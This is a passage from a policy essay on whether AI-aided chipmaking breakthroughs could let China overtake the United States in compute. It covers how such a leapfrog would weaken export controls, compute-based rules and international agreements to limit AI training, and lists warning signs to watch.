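| The lagging country can make it | 25% | 85% | 40% |
| Volume arrives in time | 25% | 85% | 40% |
| The leader does not match it | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **All four** | **0.4%** | **13.7%** | **3.8%** |

The chance of a leapfrog more than doubles, and about nine tenths of it comes from the case where AI becomes far more capable.

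However, the leader would have this AI too. Far more capable AI might help the leader respond faster. If the leader's chance of failing to match the improvement were 5 percent with such AI and 25 percent without it, the total would drop to 1.3 percent. Such AI might instead let whoever moved first stay ahead. If the leader's chance of failing were then 50 percent with it and 10 percent without it, the total would be 8.7 percent. The total varies almost sevenfold across these versions, even though the average for each condition is the same in all of them.

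The lower figures seem more realistic, because the leading country will probably have more and better AI, as well as better factories. But leaders sometimes respond badly, as Intel and Nikon did, so an estimate well below 1 percent would be overconfident.

The first three conditions matter on their own because, if all three hold, a lagging country mass-produces a major AI-discovered improvement, whether or not the leader matches it. Given the numbers in the table, the chance of that is 19 percent, five times the chance of a leapfrog.

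### How large would the breakthrough have to be?

Suppose the lagging country has a tenth of the leader's compute. China has a little more than that now, but *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic, cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much as China if it tightened its controls. Suppose also that both countries' compute doubles every year.

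From the fourth year, the lagging country's new chips are five times better than they would otherwise have been. The leader has 800 units at the end of year three and adds another 800 in year four. The lagging country has 80 units and would have added 80, but with the better chips it adds 400.

| End of year | Leader's compute | Lagging country's compute | Share of leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 | 80 | 10% |
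| 4 | 1,600 | 480 | 30% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1,280 | 40% |
| 6 | 6,400 | 2,880 | 45% |
| 7 | 12,800 | 6,080 | 47.5% |

The share never passes half, because the lagging country now adds half as much each year as the leader does. In the long run the share approaches

**starting share × improvement = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.**

To approach parity, the country needs a tenfold improvement, and to pass the leader it needs more than that.

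The lagging country can close the remaining gap by growing production faster. If it tripled its yearly additions every year after year four while the leader kept doubling, it would add more than the leader in year six and own more compute by the end of year seven. It could also catch up without a breakthrough. At these growth rates, a tenfold gap in yearly additions closes in 5.7 years and a twofold gap in 1.7, so the fivefold improvement saves four years.

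If the leader copied the better chip after two years, most of the gain would disappear. The lagging country's share would fall from 40 percent at the end of year five to 15 percent a year later, because the leader would apply the same improvement to ten times as many chips.

The example overstates China's gain because it applies the improvement to all new compute. China imports, smuggles and rents much of what it uses, and a domestic breakthrough would improve only the chips it makes itself. Electricity is unlikely to hold China back. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report by the American research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that by 2030 China will have enough power for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American chips, more than twice the projected American capacity. Huawei's system needs about 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing, which reduces the figure to the equivalent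 of roughly 110 gigawatts.

A chip that saves energy would help the United States more than China, because power limits American data centres. China would benefit more from a cheap way to make ordinary chips in huge numbers.

### Which policies depend on chips being hard to make?

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give four reasons why governments can govern AI through its chips: large data centres are easy to detect, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, chips and their performance are easy to measure, and a few companies control key steps of production. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because people can copy them at almost no cost.

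**Export controls** would be weakened the most. They work by withholding what the buyer cannot make. If China could make competitive chips with its own machines, refusing to sell it chips would mostly cost American companies money. The controls are already hard to enforce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they rely on governments being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, spot diversion through other countries and stop buyers from combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. If a chip were made and used in China, there would be no export to check. China could also sell its chips to countries that the US government had refused.

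**Domestic rules based on compute** would lose less of their effect. A government could still require its own AI companies to report large training runs, or its cloud companies to identify their customers. Sastry and colleagues argue that better hardware would not remove the need for large amounts of compute, and that a small number of companies would probably still build the most capable models. They also considered optical computing mostly speculative at the time.

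But these rules are tolerable partly because they affect so few chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centres. If ordinary factories could make good AI chips, regulators would have to watch far more of the industry, and much of it would be in China. Rhodium Group puts China's share of the world's older-generation chip production at 40 percent in 2025 and expects about half by 2030. Regulators would also need a new way to compare analogue and photonic chips with digital chips, whose operations can be counted.

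**Agreements to slow AI** depend even more directly on chips being scarce. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, and inspectors would track new chips from the few places that can make them. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely chips are to spread and production bottlenecks are to loosen.

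Tracking production matters because hidden chips are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 30 percent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would perform the banned 10^24 operations in about four days. An agreement therefore cannot rely on searching for suspicious buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise recommends tracking chips instead of data centres.

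Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret fab could not make frontier AI chips today, because such fabs are too large and complex. They expect this to change if AI systems become dangerous with less compute. A simpler way to make chips would also make a secret fab more feasible. If the new chips were also five times as energy-efficient, a hidden 10-megawatt site could hold the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. Even a small fab would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so inspectors would have some chance of stopping production.

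Scher and colleagues would also ban research that undermines verification, which might cover this kind of discovery. But they plan to enforce their research bans partly through interviews and whistleblowers, and they rely on few people having the necessary skills. This approach would work less well if AI did most of the research.

A leapfrog would change the negotiations too. The United States and its allies could currently halt most of the world's production of advanced AI chips by themselves, because the essential companies are in their countries. After a Chinese leapfrog, they would need China's agreement to do so.

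The effect of a leapfrog on compute governance would depend on how hard the new technology was to copy. If it was as hard as EUV, China would gain a chokepoint like the one the United States and the Netherlands have now, and governments could still control AI through chips. If it was easy, no country would have a chokepoint. The current leader would also copy it quickly, so compute governance could fail even if the same country stayed ahead.

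### Does it matter where chips are made?

Some people think the location of chip production matters much less than this suggests. If extremely powerful AI arrives within two or three years, the fabs that will supply it already exist, and a breakthrough now would come too late. If AI spreads slowly over decades, chips will tend to go wherever people can earn the most with them, through trade, rental or smuggling. They compare chips to oil, which did more for the countries that built industries with it than for many that pumped it. On this view, governments should worry less about fabs and more about how quickly hospitals, factories and offices adopt AI.

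China's government seems to take AI adoption seriously. Rhodium Group reports that the government wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2029. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of 2025 downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

But adoption also takes chips. Rhodium Group expects China's plans to require a massive expansion of its data centres, because AI agents that work through long tasks need a lot of compute. The argument from trade also assumes that governments will let chips be traded across borders, which they are least likely to do when AI is most valuable. Finally, the argument works better for very fast or very slow progress than for anything in between. If the most important advances come in five to ten years, a change in chip production would have time to matter, but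 chips might not have time to spread evenly.

Access to chips matters more than where they are made. The United States can lead in AI with 10 percent of the world's wafer fabrication because Taiwan and South Korea sell it the chips it needs. A manufacturing breakthrough is therefore most valuable to a country whose suppliers refuse to sell.

### Do export controls delay China or drive it to innovate?

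Anthropic argues for stricter controls using two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, limits Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres and prevents them from copying American models, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the United States leaves these gaps open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind and spread faster through the economy and the armed forces. The US rule on rented chips that took effect in November does part of what Anthropic wanted.

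Anthropic rejects the objection that controls push China to innovate, saying that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began. It adds that better algorithms multiply the value of compute but do not replace it, and that companies need compute to discover those algorithms. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so stricter controls would help its business. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, accuses the company of dogmatism and of ignoring evidence against its position.

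Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) favours selling more chips. It argued in February that AI progress had plateaued, so a few years' delay would not give the United States a decisive advantage. The claim of a plateau now looks wrong. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, and AI has become much better at research since then.

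The commercial argument in the Brookings commentary has held up better. Controls shut American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese competitors. As a compromise, the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, limited to half the volume sold to American customers, with a quarter of the price going to the US government.

Rhodium Group takes a position between these two. It thinks controls on tools cannot freeze Chinese chipmaking at its present level, and advises the United States and its partners to protect their lead in total compute instead. It says they should close gaps in the controls and avoid helping China, but expect China to keep improving. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2035, China threatens to withhold critical minerals, Washington relaxes its controls, and China eventually makes a breakthrough comparable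 to EUV. The scenario is not a forecast, but it shows how a Chinese breakthrough could follow from weaker controls as well as stricter ones.

The evidence suggests that controls both delay China and encourage it to build its own industry. They limit Huawei's access to memory and SMIC's access to scanners, but they also give Chinese toolmakers customers they might not otherwise have. Rhodium Group found that sales by China's five largest toolmakers grew at 36 percent a year in the seven quarters after mid-2024, while the five largest foreign toolmakers' sales in China fell by 3 percent a year. AI Futures Project notes that Chinese fabs still prefer ASML's scanners when they can get them, so a ban on those scanners would give domestic ones their best chance to improve.

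A rough calculation shows how strong this effect would have to be to outweigh the delay. Suppose the lagging country would have 30 percent of the leader's compute without controls and 10 percent with them. A leapfrog would give it 150 percent, and controls raise the chance of one from 2 to 4 percent. Its expected share of the leader's compute is then

**without controls: 0.98 × 30 + 0.02 × 150 ≈ 32 percent,**

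**with controls: 0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × 150 ≈ 16 percent.**

Controls would have to raise the chance of a leapfrog to 16 percent before the two came out equal. With these hypothetical numbers, the risk of provoking a breakthrough is a weak argument against controls. But an average can mislead, and a government that feared being overtaken far more than losing part of its lead might reasonably reject controls.

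The risk of a leapfrog is a better reason to treat chips and chipmaking machines differently. Selling finished chips gives China compute immediately but takes some customers away from Huawei. Selling scanners lets Chinese fabs make more chips and learn from each one. A government worried mainly about a leapfrog could therefore accept some chip sales while tightly controlling machines. Beijing puts its own conditions on chip imports to protect its drive for self-reliance, which limits the effect of such sales.

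### What would be a warning sign?

Announcements of new machines are weak evidence. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* questions how much they reveal about China's actual capacity and warns about posturing on the subject. AI Futures Project suggests watching whether chipmakers use domestic machines on real wafers. The table gives starting figures for several signs. The scanner count comes from James, and earlier sections gave the sources for the other figures.

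| What to watch | Position in late 2026 | What would be a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese immersion scanners | About 5 planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, against ASML's 130 in 2026 | SMIC uses them for the finest layers of chips it sells |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | None in volume as of November | Yields close to SK Hynix's, or good AI chips that don't need it |
| Stacked chips such as the DF1000 | First shipments due by the end of the year | Good independent tests and large repeat orders |
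| Huawei's output of compute | Under 4% of Nvidia's | A share that rises for several years while Nvidia keeps growing |
| AI in process development | Successes mostly in simulation | A fab reaches a good yield on a new process with far fewer test wafers |

The scanners and the memory would mainly be signs of catching up. AI Futures Project reports a useful benchmark from Chinese researchers and chip executives, who aim by 2030 to have stable production at 14 nanometres with Chinese equipment and a trial 7-nanometre line that uses no foreign tools. Full production on such a line by 2028 would suggest that most existing forecasts were too slow, and would raise the question of how much of the speed came from AI.

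A country with a breakthrough might keep it secret, so outsiders should also watch what it buys and builds. Unusually large orders for bonding machines could point to stacked chips. Satellite images might show new data centres using more power than the country's known supply of chips would need.

The clearest sign that a lagging country had passed the leader in some technology would be the leader copying that technology. Nvidia and TSMC have engineers who can judge a rival's chip by taking it apart, and they would not redesign their own products based only on a rival's claims.
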